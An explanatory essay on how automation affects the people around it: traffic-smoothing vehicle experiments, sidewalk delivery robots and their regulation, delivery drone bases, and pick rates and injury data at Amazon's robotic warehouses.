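| Software that estimated the target itself | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

In the first test, fuel use across all the cars fell by 42.5% and hard braking almost disappeared. The result depended on the target speed. When the observer raised it from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, the controlled car went faster than the traffic, caught up with the car ahead, braked, and set off another wave. In the second test, a person smoothed the traffic without automation, though the fuel saving was about half as large.

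The conditions of the ring experiment suited the method. Stern and colleagues had told the other drivers not to overtake and to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth the wave themselves. The one controlled car also influences every other car on a ring, because the cars behind it are also the cars ahead of it, whereas on a highway it can influence only the traffic behind. Ji and colleagues add that waves on the ring were about ten times as dense as on real highways.

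### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In 2019 several of the same researchers formed the CIRCLES consortium to try the method in ordinary traffic. It aimed to make highway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). From 14 to 18 November 2022 it ran a test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The consortium trained 170 recruited drivers to take 100 cars round loops of about seven miles each way during the morning rush. The cars, which were Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs, were only partly self-driving. People steered them, while software controlled their speed by taking over the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the one ahead.

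*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of control. A central program, the Speed Planner, estimated traffic conditions down the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. It used reports that the fleet's own cars sent every second and a commercial traffic feed, which ran about three minutes late and averaged all lanes together. A controller inside each car then combined the target with the car's sensor data on the vehicle ahead.

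The consortium trained the Nissans' in-car controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve a score. According to Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, the score penalised fuel use, sharp acceleration, departures from the planner's speed, and gaps that were too short or too long. In a simulation based on real Interstate 24 traffic, traffic travelled 9.1% further per gallon when 4% of the cars used the controller.

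All 100 cars ran the controller with a working server on only one day of the week, Friday. On Monday the main fleet ran ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept it off the road. On Wednesday the planner's server went offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all.

The clearest published result concerns a single Toyota, which used a different controller. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) tracked it through one wave on the Wednesday, using 276 roadside cameras that record every vehicle on a four-mile stretch. The variance of speed, a measure of how much speeds differ from their average, was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the Toyota than in the 1.4 kilometres ahead. The effect faded after about 600 metres, and there was no reduction over the full 1.4 kilometres behind. If that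 is typical, an operator would need a controlled car roughly every 600 metres in each lane.

Jang and colleagues report signs that the fleet as a whole reduced waves, but they warn that further analysis may change their findings. Ji and colleagues list a fuel saving of 12 to 16% from this field data, estimated with a model that converts recorded speeds into fuel use. Nobody can observe how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Comparing Monday with Friday does not solve this, because waves vary a great deal from one morning to the next.

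Ji and colleagues measured that variation in 2026. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from nine weeks of recordings made by the same cameras in 2024, and calculated how much carbon dioxide each car would have saved by driving as smoothly as possible without falling too far behind its real position. An extra gap of 32 metres would save 6 to 11%, depending on the lane, and a gap of 0.1 miles (160 metres) about 10 to 14%. The daily average at the longer gap ranged from 2.5% to about 17%, and was lowest on a day when an incident had closed several lanes. Heavy trucks could save two to three times as much as cars. These are upper limits for one car at a time, and they assume that nobody moves into the gap.

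Ordinary cruise control may amplify the traffic waves that the consortium wanted to smooth. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that small disturbances died out among 25 people driving in a line. In their simulation of 25 cars with commercial cruise control, similar disturbances grew into six waves. The human result need not contradict Sugiyama's, because a disturbance on a ring comes back to the driver who started it, while in a line it leaves at the rear. The contrast between people and cruise control is less secure because the study compared real drivers with simulated cars. Still, the benefit on Interstate 24 came from particular controllers and cannot be assumed for automation in general.

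### Drivers who fill the gap

A gap long enough to absorb a stop-and-go wave looks like free space to other drivers. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field tests, drivers cut into the gap and impatient ones tailgated the car that kept it. A close cut-in could also switch off the controller in Hayat's Toyota, and the driver then had to rebuild the gap by hand. Drivers already leave less room when they pull in ahead of a Waymo than ahead of other cars, and a wave-smoothing car leaves them a much larger gap to pull into.

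*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes controllers that respond to the cars behind as well as those ahead. It predicts that drivers behind will overtake less if the controlled car takes their interests into account. The analysis covers a single lane, where nobody can overtake, so it does not test this prediction.

People may also drive differently because of the vehicle in front of them, without having changed their habits. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive a 12.7-kilometre motorway four times in a virtual-reality simulator, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the vehicles around them. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when 20% of the surrounding vehicles were automated trucks, and 18.1% when 80%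 were.

Drivers left longer gaps behind automated trucks than behind cars, and neither gap changed with the share of trucks on the road. Their average gap grew as trucks were added because they spent more of their following time behind one, 48% in the condition with the most trucks compared with 8% in the condition with the fewest. This doesn't show that the trucks taught drivers to be more cautious, and the increase would presumably disappear once the trucks left the road.

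All the simulated trucks were automated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of following a 15-metre vehicle. The drivers were aged 18 to 45 and were recruited through emails to university students. The experiment also used a headset, in which people tend to underestimate distances. Chen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from road studies in which people followed trucks more closely than cars, and from a simulator study in which drivers left a shorter time gap behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one.

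### Robotaxis at the speed limit

A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit could slow the cars behind it, even if nobody intends it to smooth traffic. On a street with one lane in each direction, drivers stuck behind a robotaxi going 25 miles an hour can go no faster than that. On a wider road, they can change lanes to pass it.

The ring test offers some support for the mechanism. When Stern and colleagues first set their car to 6.5 metres per second, below the speed at which it worked best, slightly fewer cars passed per hour than while the wave was running. The cut-in recordings also fit the mechanism, since drivers who pulled in ahead of a Waymo were typically going faster than it was. Neither study measured how fast people drive behind a robotaxi on a city street. Researchers could measure this by comparing cars behind robotaxis with cars behind human drivers at the same place and hour.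 If robotaxis do slow the drivers behind them, they are keeping those drivers to a posted speed limit that already applies to them.

### Steering people who have not been told

On Interstate 24, a server supplied the speed for the consortium's controlled cars, and the drivers around them could not see that speed. The consortium's drivers had volunteered, unlike the people in the 30 to 100 human-driven cars around each controlled car.

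One argument for using self-driving cars to smooth traffic is that other drivers benefit too. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, said the cars would not end congestion but would bring steadier rides, lower fuel costs and cleaner air to "all vehicles on the road, not just the automated vehicles". Another argument is that anyone may lawfully drive at a steady speed and leave a long gap without explaining why to the driver behind.

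That argument is weaker when one operator runs a whole fleet, because a mistake then affects everyone at once. One of the controllers that Jang and colleagues simulated saved fuel in jams but cut average speed by 27.5% on a free-flowing road, so they used a different one above 60 miles an hour. If the fault had reached the highway, drivers behind the controlled cars would have met slow traffic with no visible cause, which they are used to. Highway agencies already smooth traffic with variable speed limits on overhead signs. Drivers who think such a limit is wrong can see it and find out which agency posted it.

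Someone must also decide how much weight to give the people behind the controlled car. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, make this a setting, an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. At 0 the car is controlled only for its own efficiency, at 90 only for that of the traffic, and in between for both. They have tested the setting only in simulation. On a real road, the car's maker or operator would choose the angle, and their paying passenger might prefer a lower angle than the drivers behind would.

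Speed-assistance systems influence drivers more openly, because drivers know the system is there and the speed limit is public. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. It works out the speed limit from cameras or maps, then warns the driver or reduces engine power. The driver can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off, so it is near the soft end of the scale of speeding controls that Brownsword borrows from O'Malley.

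Drivers behind a wave-smoothing car can opt out only by overtaking it, and if enough of them do, the gap ahead of it fills and the wave returns. The method works best when people cannot easily opt out, which is a good reason for a public road authority to approve the target speeds and post signs saying that controlled cars are in use. The signs might encourage some drivers to overtake and fill the gap. In the experiment by Stern and colleagues, the waves shrank even though drivers had been told that one car would switch in and out of automatic control, but those drivers had no second lane to move into.

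## Delivery robots on the pavement

A driver stuck behind a wave-smoothing car can usually change lanes, but someone who meets a delivery robot on a narrow pavement often has no room to move aside. The robot stops when its software is unsure what to do. This caution is little help on a pavement, because the stopped robot is still in the way and other people have to go round it, whereas a car that stops short of a crossing leaves the crossing free for pedestrians.

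### How a delivery robot finds its way

*Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2023) describes the typical machine as a wheeled box about 70 cm long, 60 cm wide and 60 cm high, weighing around 23 kg. It carries about 10 kg of goods within 6 km of its base at up to 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

Before its robots start work in a district, the company maps the pavements, kerbs and crossings. Software plans each route on this map and has to keep track of the robot's position. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, an error large enough to put a robot in the road, so the software also compares what the cameras and other sensors detect with landmarks on the map. As the robot moves, the software keeps estimating where nearby people and objects will be over the next few seconds. It discards any path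 that comes too close to them and chooses the best remaining one. The freezing robot problem arises on a pavement when no path is left and the robot brakes.

When a robot runs into trouble, a person may have to step in. The Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables* reports how Yariel Diaz, who handles accessibility and government relations for the delivery company Serve Robotics, described its system to city commissioners in Coral Gables, Florida. The robots mostly drive themselves, but a remote supervisor watches each moving robot through its camera and sensors and can take over. (Companies have sometimes given footage from such cameras to the police.) A robot that can't get out of a situation quickly stops and waits for the supervisor to decide what to do. Another company, Starship Technologies, says its robots are 99 to 100% autonomous. Kovacic and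 colleagues note that such figures cover only the task the company programmed, and that regulators everywhere require a human to monitor the robot, on the spot or from a distance.

When a pedestrian blocks a delivery robot, the company loses a few seconds and a supervisor may have to attend to the robot. The pedestrian can usually solve the problem faster than the supervisor can by stepping aside.

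### Who steps aside

Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed delivery robots on foot in two districts of Seoul, spending a week in each and covering the robots' whole working day. One was a crowded central district with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, where two to five knee-high robots at a time carried food from a shopping mall across a junction. The other was a new district of offices and housing on the edge of the city, with ten participating shops and 31 delivery points. Robots had worked in both for more than a year, so people had had time to get used to them. The researchers took notes on each trip and interviewed people they met along the way, including street cleaners, couriers and shopkeepers.

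People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside first. A robot that found someone in its path sounded a car horn or played a woman's voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." In the central district, many people were on their phones and did not look down, so they dodged at the last moment. The robots stayed silent when a banner, a parcel, a dog or another robot blocked the way. This makes some engineering sense, since a parcel can't move, but it also means that the company had designed its robots to get past people by asking them to move, though no law required pedestrians in Seoul to yield to robots.

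Reactions changed with the time of day. Office workers going to lunch complained that the robot was in the way, and some of those coming back patted it. A woman handing out leaflets told one robot to move along quickly. Most people who worked on the street all day said the robots didn't bother them.

Cheon and Shin interpret the yielding as a courtesy that people keep granting the robots. But they also saw people who kept a polite distance from one another touch the robots freely, fiddle with their antennas and open the lids of parked ones to look inside, which counts against this interpretation. People may instead have stepped round the robots as they would a bin. The paper mainly describes a research method, and Cheon and Shin call their findings partial. They did not count encounters or compare the robots with something similar, such as a hand trolley of the same size pushed by a courier.

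Researchers use the term accommodation work for what people do so that a robot can carry on with its job, such as clearing a path, waiting for it or changing their own route. *Walking with Robots* finds this kind of work in studies of commercial robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea. In an extreme case in Tallinn, passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in snow. The robots' owners benefit from this work without paying for it.

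*Walking with Robots* shows how the effort of making way passes from machine to person within a few seconds. Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed six hours of video of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, at a large European airport. They picked out 40 incidents and transcribed 22 short clips in detail. In one clip, a robot stops in front of a couple and a mother with her child, who stop too because they can't tell whether it is letting them pass. After a few seconds they start to walk round it. The robot then moves into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run.

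In another clip, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The customers moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled from side to side and eventually went round the end of the queue, where the last customer had to move again. Outside a toilet, a robot drove between passengers and their bags and then stopped in front of the door.

Two people on a collision course each make small adjustments that the other can see. The airport robots did not respond to people's adjustments, so politeness sometimes made matters worse. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and each delay was short. Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed trouble, so their study cannot be used to estimate how often it happens. A cleaning robot also has to cover the whole floor, including places a delivery robot would have no reason to enter. But a delivery robot that halts without showing why would puzzle pedestrians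 in the same way.

Airport staff did some of the work of accommodating the robots. When passengers getting off a plane surrounded one robot at the gate, a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The cleaners said the robots saved them time, though they also had to position and watch the machines and clean some of the floor again.

### People who cannot step aside

Most people can make way for a robot with a step and a moment's attention, but someone in a wheelchair may be unable to. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy road by the campus. A Starship robot stood motionless on the kerb ramp on the far side. Ackerman wrote in CityLab the following month that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got out by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp,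 a painful move that could have left her stuck halfway. The university paused Starship's trial and later let it resume.

The robot had not hit anyone or broken down. Waiting at the kerb is cautious, and a robot tends to wait at the ramp because that is where its route meets the road. Diaz cited similar caution as a reason for confidence in Serve's robots, saying that they line up at a crossing and wait for two or three cycles of the lights so that pedestrians can go first. A robot may therefore stand by the kerb for several minutes. This is harmless if it stays well back from the ramp, but a robot waiting on the ramp recreates what happened to Ackerman.

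Between crossings, the problem is the width of the pavement. American accessibility standards, issued under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), require a route at least 36 inches (91 cm) wide, which may narrow to 32 inches (81 cm) over a short distance. A route less than 60 inches (152 cm) wide must have a wider passing place at least every 200 feet (61 m). Newer federal guidelines for pavements raise the minimum width to 48 inches (122 cm), but they are binding only where a federal agency has adopted them. British government guidance recommends two metres where possible. The table shows how much space a robot 60 cm wide leaves on pavements of different widths.

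| Pavement width | Robot against one edge leaves | Robot in the middle leaves, on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 122 cm | 62 cm | 31 cm |
| 152 cm | 92 cm | 46 cm |
| 200 cm | 140 cm | 70 cm |
| 244 cm | 184 cm | 92 cm |

A wheelchair user can't get past the robot on a pavement of the newer minimum width, wherever the robot stands. A 152 cm pavement has just enough room if the robot keeps to the edge. If the robot stays in the middle, the pavement has to be about 2.5 metres wide.

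Serve's robots often travel in the middle of the pavement. Diaz called it the safest place, because it keeps them away from opening car doors and people who step in suddenly from the street. Rhonda Anderson, the vice mayor of Coral Gables, told the commission that the robots "straddle the center" even on wider pavements and do not move aside for disabled people. Diaz replied that a robot in difficulty stops and waits for its supervisor, and Anderson said this can force a wheelchair user to back up. Another commissioner, Ariel Fernandez, said robots had stopped to let him go first. Both accounts can be accurate, since a person on foot can walk round a stopped robot that may still block a wheelchair. In 2025 Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter, posted a video of a Serve robot that moved into his path in West Hollywood and stopped.

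Anderson considers robots blocking the pavement a clear breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), but this may be hard to establish because the width standards govern how cities build pavements and do not cover where a company may drive its robots. A complaint about a robot would have to rest on the Act's more general duties.

Blind and partially sighted people can easily walk into a low, quiet robot. A sound can warn them, and draft rules in Miami-Dade County would require an alert audible from 15 feet away. But everyone may take the sound as a signal to move, like the horn in Seoul.

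A company could deal with a case like Ackerman's by marking ramps on the map as places where robots must not wait. Making the robots keep to one side would be harder, because the company would have to accept more risk from car doors to leave room for wheelchairs. In most places, companies have made that choice themselves, unless a public authority stepped in.

### Who sets the rules

The power to admit or exclude robots lies with different bodies in different places.

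| Place | Who decides whether robots may use pavements | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | State legislature | Robots have most of a pedestrian's rights |
| Pennsylvania | State legislature | Robots count as pedestrians, under a 2020 law |
| San Francisco | City | Permits, at first only for industrial districts |
| Palo Alto | City council | Permits, with insurance |
| Chicago | City council | A pilot programme |
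| Toronto | City council, alongside the province of Ontario | A ban, since December 2021 |
| United Kingdom | Local councils, with a bill before Parliament | Local trials |

When a state classes delivery robots as pedestrians, it gives them access to pavements in every city in the state. Pennsylvania passed its law the year after Ackerman's encounter, letting robots weighing up to 550 pounds travel at 12 miles an hour on pavements. According to Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), Florida law gives a robot a pedestrian's rights and duties but requires it to yield to human pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them. Florida's cities and counties may add safety rules but, according to the Miami Herald, can't ban the robots or limit how many operate.

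This leaves Florida's cities to debate how the robots should operate. Miami Beach acted first, setting a speed limit of 8 miles an hour and requiring a $100 annual permit for each robot, according to the newspaper Miami Today. The city also barred robots from standing idle for more than 30 minutes and from using its beachfront walkways. In Coral Gables, Anderson wanted a limit of 6 miles an hour and Serve wanted 8, so the commission settled on 7. It also required the robots to always yield and gave the company six months to comply.

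The county's much more detailed draft of July 2026 would limit robots to 10 miles an hour on pavements, 6 in areas with many pedestrians and 5 on crossings. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs 3.3 metres to stop from 10 miles an hour and 1.2 metres from 6. The draft would also let robots stand idle for up to ten minutes and require a geofence that automatically enforces the speed limits and keeps robots out of prohibited areas. The geofence applies Brownsword's technological management to the robots, not to the people around them.

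Some of the draft's requirements can conflict. A robot must come to a full stop before it enters a crossing, but it must not impede access to kerb ramps. It may stop on the textured warning pad at the foot of a ramp only if it needs to in order to reach the crossing, which is close to the situation in which Ackerman was stuck. A robot that loses its connection to the operator must stop automatically, but not in a prohibited place, such as a crossing. The draft doesn't specify which rule takes priority, so an engineer would have to decide.

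The county's Transportation Committee approved rules in October, after discussing whether the robots were causing havoc or were just cute, according to Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026). Commissioners expected to take the final vote on 17 November, according to Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026). They then learned that the scheme would cost more to run than its fees would bring in, which the county code forbids, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026). An amendment filed in the Florida Legislature (2026) in February proposed to stop cities and counties from charging operating fees for robots unless a state law expressly allowed it, which would leave a county under both restrictions with no way to pay for regulating them.

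California's cities had more freedom and made different choices. Kovacic and colleagues interviewed officials and companies there in autumn 2018, so they describe the first round of rules. San Francisco found out about its robots by accident, when Erica Maybaum, who worked for Norman Yee, a member of the city's governing board, noticed a blog article about one. She called the public works department, the transport agency, the police and the board member for the district, and none of them knew about it. The rules that kept bicycles and Segways off pavements did not clearly cover the robots.

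Yee proposed a ban in 2017, complaining that the city had taught companies to "act now and ask for forgiveness later". Neighbourhood, parents' and pedestrian groups supported him, but some colleagues doubted there was a problem. The city chose to require permits instead, and its public works director could change their conditions at any time.

Palo Alto, which has wider and emptier pavements, required companies to carry $2 million to $4 million of insurance and report any serious collision within 24 hours. When the city revised its rules, Starship asked for longer permits, a larger area and a speed limit of 5 miles an hour instead of 2.4, and the council agreed to all three. Kovacic and colleagues argue that rules written around the first company to arrive tend to suit that company's robot. The insurance requirement also keeps out firms that can't afford it. Several companies moved to university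 campuses, where they could deal with one institution that sets its own rules. Students who object have to complain to the university.

After disability advocates campaigned for a ban, Toronto's council barred delivery robots from pavements and cycle paths until the province of Ontario had a pilot programme for them. The ban spares pedestrians from having to adjust to the robots, but it also prevents anyone from learning whether slower robots that kept to one side would have been acceptable.

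Chicago's council authorised a pilot before most residents had met a robot. A later petition asked the city to halt the pilot until officials published safety and accessibility data. Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed his constituents and then opposed any expansion into his ward. Chicagoans could thus press a local politician about whether robots should use particular streets, while Floridians can press theirs only about details such as speed.

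In Britain, the dispute is over whether anyone has properly decided to allow delivery robots on pavements. Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for people on foot, called for an outright ban in October 2026, saying robots were already running in seven towns and cities without laws to govern them, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The charity cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said robots should not be on pavements, but did not give the sample size or dates. Simon Lightwood, answering in Parliament for the transport department, said robots operate in partnership with local authorities. He also said new trials under the Regulating for Growth Bill would create "a clear, lawful route to market", which suggests the present legal position is unclear. Under the bill, local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial,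 and ministers have promised a public consultation before any permanent rules.

Miki Kuusi, chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, which planned to start using robots in London that autumn, said that people's fears fade once they see the robots blend in. Experience in Seoul partly supports this. People who worked on the streets there had stopped paying the robots much attention, but they were still the ones who moved out of the way.

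### Delivery drones and the ground beneath them

Cities have even less control over deliveries by air. Because the FAA controls flight, an American city can restrict delivery drones only through the land they take off from. In September 2026 Amazon applied to Portland, Oregon, for permission to build a drone base at one of its warehouses. Neighbours objected to the likely noise and loss of privacy. On 14 October the city council voted 11–0 to consider a moratorium on building such bases, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026). State law required the council to wait at least 45 days before voting on the moratorium itself. Elana Pirtle-Guiney, one of its sponsors, described it as a pause while the city wrote rules.

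On 7 December, before the vote, Kaye (2026) reported in *For Drone Deliveries in Flight* that other places had also turned to restrictions on launch sites. One was Westborough, Massachusetts, and CBS News' *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries* described overwhelming support among residents there.

A city's control over its land gives it only limited power over delivery drones. Amazon's drones carry packages under five pounds up to 7.5 miles, so one base can serve about 177 square miles, more than the whole area of Portland. If Amazon built its base just outside the city limits, its drones could still fly over many of the same houses, and residents would have to take their objections to a neighbouring council they did not elect.

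## Warehouse robots and the pace of work

Amazon's warehouse workers, unlike residents who live under its drone routes, have a contract with the company, which can tell them how fast to work beside its machines. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and now has a million robots and more than 300 facilities, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. Many of the robots carry shelves of goods to workers who would otherwise walk to them.

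### How the shelves come to the worker

In a traditional warehouse, a picker collects the goods for customers' orders by walking to each shelf, taking an item and putting it in a container. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) treats this walking as wasted motion that robots can remove. Software may already choose the picker's route and log each scan, but the picker sets the walking speed and rests their arms between items.

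In a robotic warehouse, the picker stands at a station at the edge of the area where the robots drive. Software works out which shelves hold the goods and in what order to send them. A flat robot drives under a tall shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to the queue for the station. The picker reads a screen, finds the item, scans it and drops it in a bin. Once the picker has taken everything needed from that shelf, the robot drives away and the next one moves up. Workers who put goods into storage do the same job in reverse. Nobody steers the robots remotely, though people step in when something falls or jams.

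The scanner also times the worker. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, describes how managers in Amazon's warehouses can see each person's "rate" (items handled per hour), "takt time" (the average number of seconds between scans) and idle time.

A walking picker can slow down for a moment without anyone noticing, but at a station every pause lengthens the gap between two scans. The shelf would wait, so the pressure to carry on comes from the record of the delay and what a manager may do with it. One worker told the committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift, including time spent stretching, in the toilet or waiting for a broken machine. To make up for a five-minute absence within the hour, he has to average just under 12 seconds for the remaining 55 minutes. In another case,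 a manager questioned a worker about 48 minutes of idle time. The worker said he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

### Nine seconds an item

In 2020 the news organisation Reveal investigated Amazon's robotic warehouses. It found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones (Carrier Management, 2020), or one item every 36 seconds compared with one every 9 seconds. If finding the item on the shelf and scanning it takes 9 seconds in both places, the walking picker spends the other 27 seconds getting from shelf to shelf.

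The robots save those 27 seconds, and the quota determines who benefits. At 400 items an hour, the picker spends that time picking three more items. At 200, the picker would still handle twice as many items as before and have 9 seconds of rest after each one. The table shows the effect of various rates over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

| Pickers' rate | Items per hour | Seconds per item | Items per shift |
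|---|---|---|---|
| Expected when walking (Reveal) | 100 | 36 | 900 |
| Limit proposed by an Amazon team to protect backs | 216 | 17 | 1,940 |
| Average the same team found at robotic sites | 266 | 14 | 2,398 |
| Highest expected at robotic sites (Reveal) | 400 | 9 | 3,600 |
| Highest that a worker reported to the Senate committee | 450 | 8 | 4,050 |

A picker working at 400 items an hour would reach the proposed limit in less than five hours. The increase in pace is sometimes less than fourfold. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes online posts in which Amazon workers reported pick rates two to three times higher at robotic sites in some cases. Some called the work "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to working in the older warehouses, while others complained of burnout.

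Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, so most people meet them. According to the company's lawyers, it compares people doing the same work at the same site and may discipline the slowest 5%. There is always a slowest 5%, however fast everyone works, so a person who keeps the same pace may fall into that group if colleagues speed up. In 2020, Amazon flagged only people who were also working at half the expected rate or less, which would protect most slower workers from discipline. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applied. Amazon told it that very few people lose their jobs this way.

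Amazon also offers games on the workstation screens, and workers advance in them by working faster. According to its internal audit software, workers who play the games become 20% more productive over time. Amazon said that they are voluntary and not intended to make people work faster.

### Rules for people near the robots

Amazon has traditionally kept people away from moving robots. Fortune (2019) described six-foot shelves moving behind a chain-link fence and an employee, Taillon, whose job was to go in when a toy fell or the robots jammed. She wore a light-up belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route. Amazon calls this kind of equipment a robotic tech vest. Before it existed, staff had to use the control system to mark the squares of floor where they would work. Taillon said that hearing robots she could not see was "a little nerve-racking at first".

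Robots on this floor give way only to people wearing the right equipment. The fence keeps everyone else out, which makes it an example of what Brownsword calls technological management, applied here by an employer to its staff.

Newer robots work outside fenced areas. Proteus, which looks like an oversized robot vacuum cleaner and moves bins of packages, works alongside staff, according to Fortune (2025). Such robots have to rely on sensors instead of fences to keep people safe. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes one method, in which software defines zones of varying danger around each robot and updates them as it moves. The paper also cites a review that found safety standards falling behind the technology.

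A robot that stops for everyone is less likely to get stuck in a warehouse than on a street, because managers can mark out lanes and train staff to keep them clear, and workers gain nothing by holding up a robot.

### Injuries at robotic warehouses

Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reported that Reveal had used Amazon's internal records to compare its warehouses. Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at sites with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated a similar gap for 2019. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, 54% more than the others.

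Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, reached a different result with records from 141 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2020. They estimated that, where Amazon had introduced robots, severe injuries were 40% less common and non-severe injuries were 77% more common. Severe injuries are ones that make someone miss work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries include sprains and strains after which people stay at work, often on lighter duties.

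Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a serious injury. Reveal and the unions counted an injury as serious if the worker missed days or had to move to restricted duties. If a picker strains a shoulder and spends a month on light work, the injury is therefore serious in their figures but non-severe in the study by Burtch and colleagues.

Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the mix. On these estimates, a warehouse with ten severe and ten non-severe injuries a year would have six severe and about 18 non-severe ones after automation, raising the total from 20 to 24. The total rises wherever non-severe injuries are more than about half as common as severe ones. How an injury is classified also depends partly on management, because an injured person misses fewer days if the employer has light work to offer. If robotic sites offer more light work,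 that would explain some of the shift from severe to non-severe injuries, even if the injuries were no milder.

These comparisons are not experiments, because Amazon chose which warehouses to automate. It uses robots mainly for smaller items, and its non-robotic sites include those that store bulky goods. Heavy goods could make those sites look more dangerous for reasons unrelated to automation. In an earlier version of their paper, Burtch and colleagues partly addressed this by studying periods of heavy demand such as Black Friday and Prime Day. During those periods, sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at older, non-robotic ones, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures. A building's age and the size of its goods change little in a week, so the extra strains probably came from the workload.

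According to Amazon data reported by GeekWire, the rate of recordable injuries in 2022 was 15% lower at robotic sites than at other sites, and the rate of injuries causing missed work was 18% lower. BTW Media points out that such company comparisons are observational, so they have the same weakness as Reveal's. The gap may have closed after 2020, or sites without robots may handle heavier goods. In more recent safety data, Amazon says strains and sprains account for more than half of its recordable injuries, and that their rate has fallen by 43%. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), an article on whether robots could dictate the pace of work, cited the 77% estimate in October, although that estimate describes warehouses only up to 2020.

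The Senate committee calculated that Amazon as a whole had 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, 31% more than the average for US warehouses and nearly double the rate at warehouses run by other companies. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the average rate was 5.4, because its own sites in this comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee objected that most Amazon warehouses have fewer than 1,000 employees and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the workers in the larger ones, so Amazon is largely comparing itself with itself.

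Amazon also replied that between 2019 and 2023 its recordable injury rate fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. The committee noted that 2019 was an unusually bad year. Amazon also says the faster deliveries come from storing goods closer to customers, without pushing people harder. If so, faster deliveries and falling injury rates are weak evidence of what happens when people pick faster.

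### Separating the robot from the quota

A robot can make a picker's work more repetitive even if the employer sets no quota, but a quota determines how many times an hour the picker repeats the movement. Keeping the robots and lowering the quota would show how much each contributes to the repetition. Amazon considered doing something similar.

In 2020 an internal Amazon team called Project Soteria analysed 42 possible causes of injury and found that injury rates rose with the number of items people handled per hour. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness, though some workers may have been in pain already, slowed down and received a warning before they reported the injury. When Amazon stopped issuing those warnings in March 2020, injuries fell, and the team credited the pause with part of the fall. But much else changed during the pandemic,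 including the introduction of unlimited unpaid leave for staff. The team asked to keep the pause, but Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not harm productivity.

Soteria later proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf arrived. For a picker who takes three items from each shelf at 9 seconds an item, a 10-second gap would cut the rate from 400 items an hour to about 290, and a 15-second gap would cut it to about 257. The robots and the picker's movements would stay the same, so a trial would have separated the effect of pace from the effect of automation better than comparing buildings.

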